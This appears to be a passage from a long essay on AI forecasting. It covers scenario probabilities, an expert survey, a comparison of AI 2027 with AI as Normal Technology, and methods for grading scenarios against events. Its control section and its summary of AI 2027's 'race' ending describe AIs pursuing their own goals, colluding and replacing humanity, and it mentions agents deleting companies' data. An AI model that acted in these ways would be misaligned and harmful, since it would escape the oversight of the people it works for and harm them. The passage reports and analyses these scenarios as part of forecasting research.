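Even a correctly calculated product is only the probability of one path. Suppose a reader gives the whole Fast Research scenario a probability of 2 percent. The probability that superintelligence arrives by the end of 2031 is higher, because it could arrive in other ways. AI might take over research a year later than in Fast Research, with everything else much the same (say 5 percent). Research might go only twice as fast, but superintelligence might need less progress than people had thought (4 percent). Or a small laboratory might find a new kind of AI that makes most of the earlier steps unnecessary (3 percent). If all four routes are mutually exclusive, together they have a probability of 14 percent.

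People seem naturally prone to overlook some of the routes to an outcome. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people who judge probability from scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. Fast Research resembles a plan that works. Research might fail to speed up because of late chip deliveries, lawsuits, staff who don't trust the AI's results or some fault that nobody has thought of, and few of these would make a good story. Slow Spread includes only scarce chips and slow experiments, so slow progress from any cause is more likely than that scenario.

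The group should therefore judge how realistic each scenario is separately from the outcomes people care about. Someone who finds Slow Spread more realistic than Fast Research can, without contradiction, worry more about superintelligence by 2031 than someone who ranks them the other way round.

### A panel that chooses between three futures

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by using very broad scenarios. One question in its regular survey of AI experts describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The descriptions list things that AI can do by then, such as writing a good novel or loading a dishwasher. In results from late 2025, the experts on average gave slow progress 28 percent and rapid progress 23 percent, which leaves about half for moderate progress. The answers have to add up to 100 percent, so totals like those in Tetlock's experiment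 can't occur.

One critic objected that the three descriptions leave out many futures, including one in which AI makes no meaningful progress. But the experts were asked which scenario would best match the world, so every future falls under one of the three, and a stagnant 2030 would presumably count as slow progress. The 28 percent includes futures much slower than the slow scenario, so it doesn't show how likely the experts thought that scenario was as written.

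Uneven progress in AI abilities can also make it hard to choose between scenarios. Sarma and colleagues note that a system might write code like an expert and still fail at elementary physical reasoning. If AI writes prize-winning novels in 2030 but can't load a dishwasher, experts could in good faith choose different scenarios. Asking separately about novels, code and household robots would avoid this problem, but it would not show which abilities the experts expect to arrive together.

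The question is also unusual in asking experts to predict what share of the panel will later choose each scenario as the best match, rather than how probable each scenario is. This lets the organisers score the answers without deciding for themselves what "best" means. But suppose an expert sees a 51 percent chance of progress so extreme that everyone would choose the rapid scenario, and a 49 percent chance of no progress at all. The critic wondered whether that expert should answer 51 percent or 100 percent for the rapid scenario. The expected share is 51 percent, but the most likely result is that everyone chooses it. Under a scoring rule based on squared errors, the best answer is 51 percent, while under one based on absolute errors it is 100 percent. If experts understand the task differently, the average of their answers mixes expected shares with most likely results.

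A bigger problem may be that people read the same description in very different ways, so two experts can give identical answers while expecting different futures. The critic thought the slow scenario described a substantial advance, but had met others who thought existing AI had already achieved it or very nearly had. One person might count an incoherent novel as a novel, or accept an AI that succeeds at a task half the time, while another would require it to be as reliable as a human. Some readers also treat the listed abilities as complete, while others treat them as examples of thousands more.

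Answers to a single version of a question can't show how much its wording matters. The 2023 survey of AI researchers found a 69-year gap between the forecasts for machines doing every task and for the full automation of labour. This surprised the people who ran the survey, since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. One of their possible explanations was that the question about all occupations came after questions about particular ones, and that thinking through examples had changed people's expectations. The Institute could measure the effect of its own wording by giving half of the panel a different version. A smaller group can ask each member for the least impressive world that would still count as moderate progress.

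The panel's numbers are still useful as a rough check. If everyone at a workshop gives rapid progress an 80 percent chance, they should be able to explain why they differ from the panel. But the numbers can't show whether Fast Research is more realistic than Slow Spread, because the panel's scenarios are mainly about what AI can do, while Fast Research and Slow Spread differ mostly in what causes research to speed up or stay slow.

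### Planning without probabilities

Because these numbers are so unreliable, some planners would do without them. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. These planners look for scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need preparation that nobody has done yet. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI the same way, by asking how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive. They also note that a 20 percent forecast of some event gives an official little help in judging whether a particular policy would change that figure.

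With this approach, people who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive can often agree on what to do. Governments will benefit from technical experts, independent tests of AI systems and ways to track progress whether advanced AI comes in 2030 or 2050. Sarma and colleagues call such investments robust across scenarios. Other policies, such as strict safety requirements that assume AGI is near or delaying help for workers whose jobs may disappear, make sense only on a particular timeline.

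But planners can't avoid probabilities altogether. Calling a scenario plausible already implies that its probability is above some threshold, and if that threshold is low, hundreds of scenarios will pass. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that money spent on speculative scenarios can't be spent on present problems, and that the possibility of a catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. An organisation with a limited budget has to rank its preparations somehow. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes an attempt to combine the two approaches. People first plan for several futures and then put probabilities on events, partly so that policymakers can decide what to prepare for first.

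The ratio of two scenarios' probabilities, from the earlier comparison, is sometimes enough to choose between policies. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. The first would prevent 100 units of harm if Fast Research came true, and the second would prevent 20 units if Slow Spread did. The first is better if Fast Research is more than 0.2 times as likely as Slow Spread. Both readers in the example put the ratio at 0.4, so both would choose the first programme, even though they consider Fast Research the less likely scenario and one gives it six times the probability that the other does.

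The two readers would disagree if the government could instead spend the money on hospitals, with a guaranteed benefit of 2 units. The reader who gives Fast Research a 6 percent chance expects its programme to prevent 6 units of harm on average, and would still fund it. The reader who gives it a 1 percent chance expects the programme to prevent only 1 unit, and would choose the hospitals. To settle that choice, they would have to discuss how likely AI is to take over most research at a leading company by the end of 2028, the assumption that cancelled out earlier.

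## A worked comparison of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both came out in April 2025, and people have cited them as opposites ever since. Their authors have debated in public, replied to each other in writing and published a joint essay about what they agree on. Few disagreements about AI are so well documented, so the pair is a useful test of the steps described so far.

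### The two works

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine an American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) bungle simple errands, while more specialised agents begin to change programming and research. By March 2027, the best AI writes code better than any human and thirty times as fast. During that year, AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence. The United States and China race each other and set up special economic zones, where firms face fewer obstacles.

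AI 2027 has two endings. In "race", each country relies on AI to defend it against the other, but both AIs have goals of their own. They make a deal with each other and replace humanity. In "slowdown", people keep mediocre control for long enough to muddle through, and society advances quickly alongside machines far more capable than humans. The team wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

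The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, has no characters and hardly any dates. The title means that AI is a tool, that it will affect society at the speed of earlier tools, and that people can and should stay in control of it. It doesn't mean that AI is unimportant, since Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect AI to spread in stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, people start using them, and organisations and laws eventually change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the whole process takes decades. By then AI is far more advanced than today's, and controlling it makes up a growing share of human work. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that progress would stop there, but they think that describing what comes next would be as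 futile as predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

| Question | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI research accelerate itself? | Yes, from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year | AI's share of research grows gradually; even a large speed-up wouldn't remove the limits outside the laboratory |
| How fast does AI diffuse? | Fast among AI companies, governments and armed forces | Over decades, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous |
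| Does intelligence alone confer power? | Largely, once AI is far above human level | No; power also depends on tools, access and institutions |
| Do people keep control? | Only if they make AI's goals match their own in time | Yes, through monitoring, limits and human supervision |
| Which policies follow? | None in the scenario; its authors want early preparation for superintelligence | Resilience to many kinds of harm, without restricting who can have AI |

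### A dated story and a framework

The cells on the right are vaguer, and Narayanan and Kapoor decline to make them more precise. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they say that Kokotajlo's team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045 and considers their lack of an answer a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of forecasting only makes sense within the team's worldview, because people and institutions can still bring about radically different futures. This is a weak reason to give no dates, since forecasters put probabilities on elections, which people's choices also decide.

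*AI 2027* is a story and *AI as Normal Technology* is a framework, which makes them hard to score against each other. Early events can refute a claim that something takes decades, but they can't confirm it. If *AI 2027* misses a date, its timetable is wrong, but the same events might still happen later. The framework is also much less detailed than the story, so it is fairer to compare broad claims, such as whether superintelligence would follow within a few years of automated research. *AI 2027* is a modal scenario, while Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe the median outcome, which could explain some of the gap in timing.

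*AI as Normal Technology* is also partly a recommendation. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, reduces it to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies. The choice is to remain cautious and keep supervising AI. If companies stopped supervising it in 2028, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that society had ignored their advice. A group should therefore judge the prediction and the choice separately.

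### Whether AI research can accelerate itself

Kokotajlo's team expects progress to speed up dramatically once AI does all AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research means proportionally faster progress. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade despite well-known limitations. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas had more trouble breaking through in fields that published more papers. They expect AI to gradually do more of the research, with no single moment when it begins to improve itself.

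The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* agrees with *AI as Normal Technology* that AI progress will be continuous, but points out that exponential growth is also continuous and can still be dangerously fast. It also agrees that AI research might get stuck in established ideas, but treats this as a risk in every field.

The two sides disagree more about how much AI has to learn from the real world. Self-driving cars took over two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand road trials. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress in most high-stakes work to resemble driving. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the real obstacle is how little AI learns from each example, and this could improve. A commenter who had taught people to ride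 motorcycles objected that learners countersteer correctly without being taught to or knowing they do it. They may be reusing abilities that evolution gave them, which AI would have to acquire in some other way.

The evidence since then favours Kokotajlo's team on whether research would speed up at all. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, given METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, the part of the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But only the *AI 2027* forecast depends on this speed-up. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't overcome the external bottlenecks to building and using powerful AI. They added that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI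 achieved self-improvement.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the AI community was nowhere near self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in the machine-learning conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, now calls it achievable in the laboratory. Narayanan notes that the term could mean anything from automatically testing small changes to a model, which programs have done for years, to replacing the creativity of every AI researcher in the world. Near-term self-improvement may bring big gains in speed and efficiency, which a computer can measure, but Narayanan doesn't expect it to produce humanlike creativity, which nobody knows how to test.

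### How fast AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor began with uses where errors do serious harm. They had earlier compiled a list of about 50 applications that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. When hospitals adopted a more complicated tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it missed two thirds of cases. On this evidence, AI spreads slowly in high-stakes work because institutions have good reasons to be careful.

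The AI Futures Project thinks this argument considers only the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Language models reached hospitals and law firms without official approval. In one study, 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51 percent used AI daily or several times a week. The team also doubts that companies are careful. In July 2025, the social network X released an update of its chatbot Grok that called itself "MechaHitler". X took it down briefly, and millions of people then kept asking it factual questions.

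Narayanan and Kapoor reply that making a product available to everyone is deployment, while diffusion depends on how much people use it and for what.

| Sign of rapid adoption | What closer measurement shows |
|---|---|
| 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 | It accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours |
| ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months | A year later it apparently had 200 million |
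| Most doctors use AI | In 2024 about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent in 2023 |
| ChatGPT offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer | Almost a year later, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day |

*AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that AI seems to be spreading faster than the internet did, and explains why. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet before they could afford a computer and a connection. Now everyone can use a new AI ability the day it is released, and has to decide at once whether to do so. They usually decide not to, but having to choose so often makes the change feel overwhelming.

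The figures for work hours came with an estimate that AI had raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of this range are exactly a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate seems to assume that people get a quarter more done in an hour when they use AI. It is therefore calculated from how much people use AI, not measured from what they produced. The AI Futures Project also objects that hours are a poor guide to importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon and an official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

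Most of these numbers are from 2024 and 2025, and the AI Futures Project expected its own figures to rise. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents "exploded in usefulness and popularity" in 2026. AI companies' rapid revenue growth is better evidence of real use than the number of accounts, because people rarely pay so much for something they try only once.

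The effect on the whole economy was still hard to see. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, summarised the evidence that had persuaded the journalist Derek Thompson of their view on jobs. Economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. However, growth figures are an imprecise measure of AI's effect, because building data centres raises output before AI makes any worker more productive, and a large gain in a small industry barely affects the total.

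Narayanan's keynote offers two explanations for the gap between use and results. One is that AI models are still unreliable. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes giving consistent results and recognising one's own mistakes, rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, or fail unpredictably at any task 30 percent of the time. A company can automate work with the first kind of agent but hardly with the second, and the benchmarks the team examined didn't distinguish between them.

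The other explanation is that AI speeds up only part of a job. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. Deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result take as long as before, or longer. Narayanan says that even software companies have barely begun to reorganise around AI, as factories eventually did around electricity. Translators are a more extreme case, because AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago and their employment has remained roughly stable. A historian agrees in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), and told a conference in November that people are adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

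AI has reached many people quickly, but measured productivity gains remain modest. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy so far, but it isn't much evidence against *AI 2027*. Its argument depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies face few of the obstacles that hospitals do. In November 2025, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both teams agreed that AI would continue to spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI" exists. They defined this as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do almost everything those humans do faster and more cheaply. They still disagree about how fast AI would spread after that. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence could help remove obstacles to adoption, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red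 tape.

### Whether intelligence brings power

People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but have far more control over their surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that power comes largely from knowledge and tools, and that an AI could be very intelligent without being able to do much. They also think the world's unpredictability limits how well anyone can do many tasks, and that people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

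The AI Futures Project sees no reason for forecasting ability to be limited to the human level. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best possible forecasters. Researchers later identified superforecasters who did better, and then found ways to combine many people's forecasts that did better still. The AI Futures Project also argues that evolution didn't select humans for forecasting contests, so our present abilities are unlikely to be the maximum. It concedes in a footnote that the limit might be about where we are now.

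Narayanan and Kapoor say this misses their point. They never thought biology set the limit, and they expect forecasting to improve with better polls, training and AI. They doubt that forecasting is like chess, where computing power gives a machine a decisive advantage. But this reply makes their prediction harder to test. The original essay compared AI with people who have "simple automated tools", while the guide counts AI among the tools that improve human performance. If the human team may use the same AI, it can lose only by making the AI's forecasts worse. A group should specify which tools the people may use before it treats the prediction as evidence.

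Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting and persuasion, AI might gain power in other ways. *Lab vs. Life* points out that AI no cleverer than a good researcher could still matter a great deal if a data centre ran millions of copies. In *AI 2027*, for example, such copies watch every experiment and stop the unpromising ones early, which frees chips for the rest. Narayanan's best counterexample is medicine, where testing a new treatment can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, however good the idea was. This is a strong argument against a sudden cure for cancer, but a weaker one against rapid progress in software, where experiments need chips but no patients. The evidence on whether AI could gain power in these other ways is much thinner than the evidence on diffusion, and examples from different fields support different conclusions.

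### Whether people stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends mainly on what people allow AI to do. Companies can test systems before use, monitor them, restrict their access and build in automatic cut-offs. They compare this to protecting people from fraudulent emails, where filters and secure browsers work better than trying to stop people from writing them. They expect the market to encourage such control, because a business loses money when its AI makes mistakes.

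The AI Futures Project agrees that such methods are valuable while AI is near human level, and the slowdown ending of AI 2027 depends on them. But it doubts they would work against an AI much smarter than humans. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password protects you from everyone except Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, which nothing can stop. Spy agencies therefore care about the loyalty of their staff as well as the security of their computers, and the team thinks AI developers will likewise have to care about the loyalty of their AIs. Narayanan finds this approach defeatist. He argues that if AIs owned companies and hired and fired people, that would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, whether or not the AIs meant well.

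They also disagree about how long human supervision will last. In a May 2025 debate, summarised in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kapoor said many jobs would come to consist of checking what AI does. Lifland expected this phase to be brief, ending when AI became better at checking too. Events so far fit both views. People still supervised all the research that Anthropic's Claude led in August 2026, and according to Narayanan, companies that rushed to automate have learned the harm an agent can do by deleting their data. But agents are also working alone for longer, which makes it more tempting to check them less.

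### Which policies follow

*AI 2027* recommends nothing, although its authors do. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to cope with many kinds of trouble. They oppose nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because it concentrates power and makes safety depend on a single barrier. They also think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. They call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI "speculative" because research might show that it is zero, just as further measurements settled whether an asteroid given a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth would hit.

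The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters also disagree about ordinary risks. On one forecasting site, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 percent. The team also recalls March 2020, when some people extrapolated the spread of the new coronavirus and others replied that the world usually doesn't change so quickly. It chose this case because the extrapolators were right, and it acknowledges that other scares came to nothing. But it argues that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if a situation were safe.

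The two teams agree more on policy than on the theories behind it. The AI Futures Project described its rivals as perhaps 75 percent allies. In the joint essay, both teams supported independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that current AI should not control critical systems by itself, and that a secret and rapid increase in AI abilities would be dangerous.

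Disagreement over stronger measures has grown again. The AI Futures Project now recommends the US-China agreement in *Plan A*. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued against what they called extraordinary interventions, which restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies for what others might do with their products, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. They wrote that nuclear controls worked to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to get, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. They still considered testing models before release useful because it could give defenders time to prepare.

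### The joint essay a year later

The joint essay came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where members of both teams looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who attended, then wrote a first draft, and the two teams revised it until it represented their views.

Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. Kokotajlo's side added that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrived. Most of the dispute is therefore about how likely strong AGI is within the decade. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen thought it more likely than not within ten years, with median estimates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect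 it soon, and thought people would still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

The essay also made predictions about the next few years, several of which already look too cautious.

| What both teams expected in November 2025 | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Right, and perhaps early |
| AI won't work alone for long periods before strong AGI | Wrong for some kinds of task |
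| Partly automated research will speed up progress, but not dramatically | Unclear; METR estimates a doubling at one company |
| AI won't independently discover new science by early 2029 | Probably wrong, at least in mathematics |
| People will still do most work in early 2029 | Right so far |
| AI may still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Too early to say; reliability has improved slowly |

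Kapoor and Narayanan themselves partly support the verdict on working alone. In May 2026 they examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for $916. They criticised Google for withholding the code and for calling an instruction thousands of lines long a single prompt, but wrote that the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. In science, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. People had chosen or guided some of this work, so defenders of the prediction could argue that the systems did not do it "independently", but few readers in 2025 would have thought the prediction allowed for such results.

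Both teams also expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's side agreed "only barely" at the time, and by November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They don't equate this with strong AGI, but they think it would quickly lead there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that others also brought their dates forward after METR's estimate, and that many sceptics remain.

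### Why there is no simple middle

Many people have looked for a position halfway between the two works. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their guide that this is surprisingly hard, because each work explains cause and effect differently, and parts taken from both may contradict each other. For example, a forecast of superintelligence in 2035 is not a middle position, because it still requires AI to overcome limits that Narayanan and Kapoor consider external to it. They add that if their view is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole.

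But the guide also says that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one set and reject the other. Thompson, for example, accepts that AI will change jobs slowly but thinks its risks are unlike those of earlier technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital to reorganise before using AI to cause harm. The invented scenario Slow Spread is another coherent mixture, in which AI does most AI research but progress hardly speeds up. Looking for combinations of answers that fit together seems better than averaging two dates.

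### What has narrowed and what remains

Narayanan now treats self-improvement as something a laboratory could achieve, and both sides agree that many current systems are misaligned and that their developers should disclose more. They also used to agree about what the next few years would look like, but much of that agreement ended with the new forecasts from Kokotajlo's team.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what words mean. "Normal" covers a wider range of futures than most readers expect. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, and *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether even the Industrial Revolution is a large enough comparison for that. "AGI" is similarly broad. Narayanan agrees that it already exists if the claim is that today's models could transform the economy after a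 few decades of adaptation. The two sides also measure diffusion differently, and many of the statistics they exchange would fit both accounts if each side specified whether it meant access, regular use or reorganised work.

The two sides disagree about whether AI can learn most of what it needs inside a laboratory, and clearer definitions wouldn't settle this. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to develop through long use in the world, while Kokotajlo's team expects companies to build it before most of the world has adapted to earlier systems. The evidence from 2026 supports Kokotajlo's team on how quickly AI can improve at programming and mathematics, where it can check its own answers, and Narayanan and Kapoor on how slowly this changes other people's work. Neither finding shows what would happen if an AI could do everything that AI researchers do, because no company has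 built such an AI yet.

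## How to check scenarios against events

Some of the years that scenario writers described have now passed. *What 2026 Looks Like* dates from 2021, the debate that Habryka organised from 2023, and *AI 2027* from April 2025. People have since graded all three, and some graded their own predictions. The grades depend a good deal on how the grader splits a story into claims and what they count as late.

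### The score sheet

A grader first splits the scenario into claims that could each turn out false, leaving out any that were already true at publication. For each claim, the grader writes down what would count as a hit, by what date, and which source will be used to check it. This is best done before the date arrives, when nobody knows whether a strict reading would favour the scenario. In *AI 2027*, for example, a company has written rules for its model's behaviour by late 2025, but real companies already had such documents when the scenario came out. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concede in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that "as predictions go, this was an easy one".

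If a forecast gives only an end point, whoever checks it has to work out the intermediate steps. Anthropic had predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* makes this prediction precise enough to be proven wrong and works out what would have to happen before then.

The sheet also needs more verdicts than "hit" and "miss". *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard for an essay of the same name that predicted AGI by 2027, rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also lists the evidence that would change each verdict. The grader should decide how to count partial hits before seeing the results, because the choice affects the success rate. The State of AI Report (2026), which publishes about ten predictions a year, has recorded 33 hits, 13 partial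 hits and 23 misses since 2018. Its success rate is 48 percent if partial hits count for nothing and 57 percent if they count as half.

A high hit rate may only mean that the claims were vague and therefore safe, as Lifland notes in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Attaching probabilities to claims helps with this. *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026) scores pairs of forecasts from January. Each pair gives AI about an 80 percent chance of doing one task by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of doing a harder one. With five pairs, AI should do about five of the ten tasks. If it does all ten, the forecaster was probably too cautious. Even these forecasts can be hard to score. Cotra first decided that AI could now get a paper into a top mathematics journal, then found the question more ambiguous than it had seemed.

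Finally, the sheet should have separate columns for direction and speed. If AI takes over most research at a leading company in autumn 2028, Fast Research will have been a year too fast. If AI takes over on time but progress doesn't speed up, the scenario will have been wrong about the effect of automating research rather than its timing.

### Measuring pace

A simple way to measure speed is to divide the forecast time to an event by the actual time, counting both from the date of the forecast. If an author forecasts an event 10 months ahead and it takes 15, progress was at 10/15, or 67 percent, of the forecast pace. For a quantity such as revenue, the grader finds the date for which the scenario forecast today's figure. If the scenario forecast that revenue would take 12 months to reach that figure and it took 10, the pace is 120 percent.

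An event that hasn't happened yet is still evidence about pace. If a scenario predicted it after 10 months and 15 have passed, its pace is at most 67 percent of the predicted one, and that maximum falls every month the event doesn't happen. A grader who averages only the events that have happened leaves out the slowest ones and overestimates the pace.

The measure also shows that calling a result a month late can be misleading. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) examines the forecast that AI agents would score 85 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, by about August 2025. It finds a score of 82 percent at the end of September and calls this "remarkably close". But the forecast was only about four months old in August, so a month's delay means progress ran at 80 percent of the predicted pace at best, because the score was still three points short. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged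 their own forecast more strictly, comparing it with the best score by the middle of the year, which was 74.5 percent.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a post on LessWrong, grades 35 predictions from the first three years of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario.

| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
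| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The post's own totals for the middle columns are 8 and 6, which don't match its rows. The grader calls the scoring subjective and changed several grades after comments from Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Still, the record is impressive for a story written more than a year before ChatGPT, and the grader judged the overall pace of progress accurate. Accuracy fell with each year, as you would expect when each year builds on the one before.

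Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the scenario's technical claims mostly held up, but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. The scenario correctly predicted that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves and then become agents, and it was right about the size of the largest training run in 2024. It was wrong about propaganda, which Kokotajlo has acknowledged was less effective than he feared. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, American limits on chip exports to China and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy both arrived earlier than the scenario predicted. A single figure for pace would average these early events with the late ones and hide both kinds of error.

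Nardo concludes that the same forecasters will do worse from now on, because politics and the economy increasingly determine what happens with AI. That is a reason to grade technical and political claims separately, since a good record on one may not carry over to the other.

### The six stages of 2023

In the 2023 debate, Kokotajlo's short scenario ran from a better chatbot in early 2024 to superintelligence in the second half of 2026. More than two years later, Kokotajlo thought that events had roughly reached stage 4, in which millions of people treat an AI as a colleague and researchers at AI companies are about twice as productive. Others were less sure, and one asked whether this was true of anyone but programmers. Erdil had said that stage 4 would raise his credence in AGI by 2027 from 6 to 30 percent. He couldn't remember what he had pictured, but since he didn't now feel like giving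 30 percent, he supposed he had meant something more impressive. He put actual progress at about the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in 2023, which was faster than his median but not by enough to justify such a large change. Kokotajlo then agreed that the world was at stage 4 in some ways and stage 3 in others.

Another comment suggested that the scenario fits well if every interval is multiplied by 1.7, which means events move at 59 percent of the scenario's pace. The table applies that factor from November 2023, when the debate took place.

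| Stage | In the scenario | With intervals × 1.7 | The commenter's own dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Assistant that works in the background | Mid to late 2024 | Early 2025 | Spring 2025 |
| 3. Bigger, more capable model | Early 2025 | Around the start of 2026 | Late 2025 |
| 4. AI as a colleague | Mid to late 2025 | Late 2026 | Late 2026 (expected) |
| 5. AI does nearly all AI research at one company | Early 2026 | Autumn 2027 | |
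| 6. Superintelligence | Mid to late 2026 | Mid-2028 | |

The commenter chose the factor after seeing stages 2 and 3, so its fit to those stages isn't evidence for it. Stage 4 is the first test. A single factor may also not suit the later stages, where the debaters disagreed most.

Kokotajlo pointed out that the scenario had never been his median forecast, which was a year or two longer. His median would have put superintelligence 45 to 57 months after the debate, compared with about 33 months in the scenario. Stretching the scenario to match the observed pace of events puts superintelligence at about 56 months. Events were therefore moving at 59 percent of the scenario's pace, but at 80 to 100 percent of the pace Kokotajlo expected.

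Erdil's median world was much too slow on two points. He expected an AI company to earn about $30 billion a year within ten years. Less than three years later, in September 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate extended over a full year) was around $65 billion, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). That is at least three and a half times the pace Erdil expected. He also thought AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and it reached that standard in 20 months. By October 2026, it had also solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics (Todd, 2026). Erdil's expectation that AI would not transform the wider economy has held up so far, but he put that transformation decades away, so three years are a weak test.

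### *AI 2027* so far

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's predictions for 2025 in February 2026 and put the overall pace at about 65 percent.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
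| Leading company's head start over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

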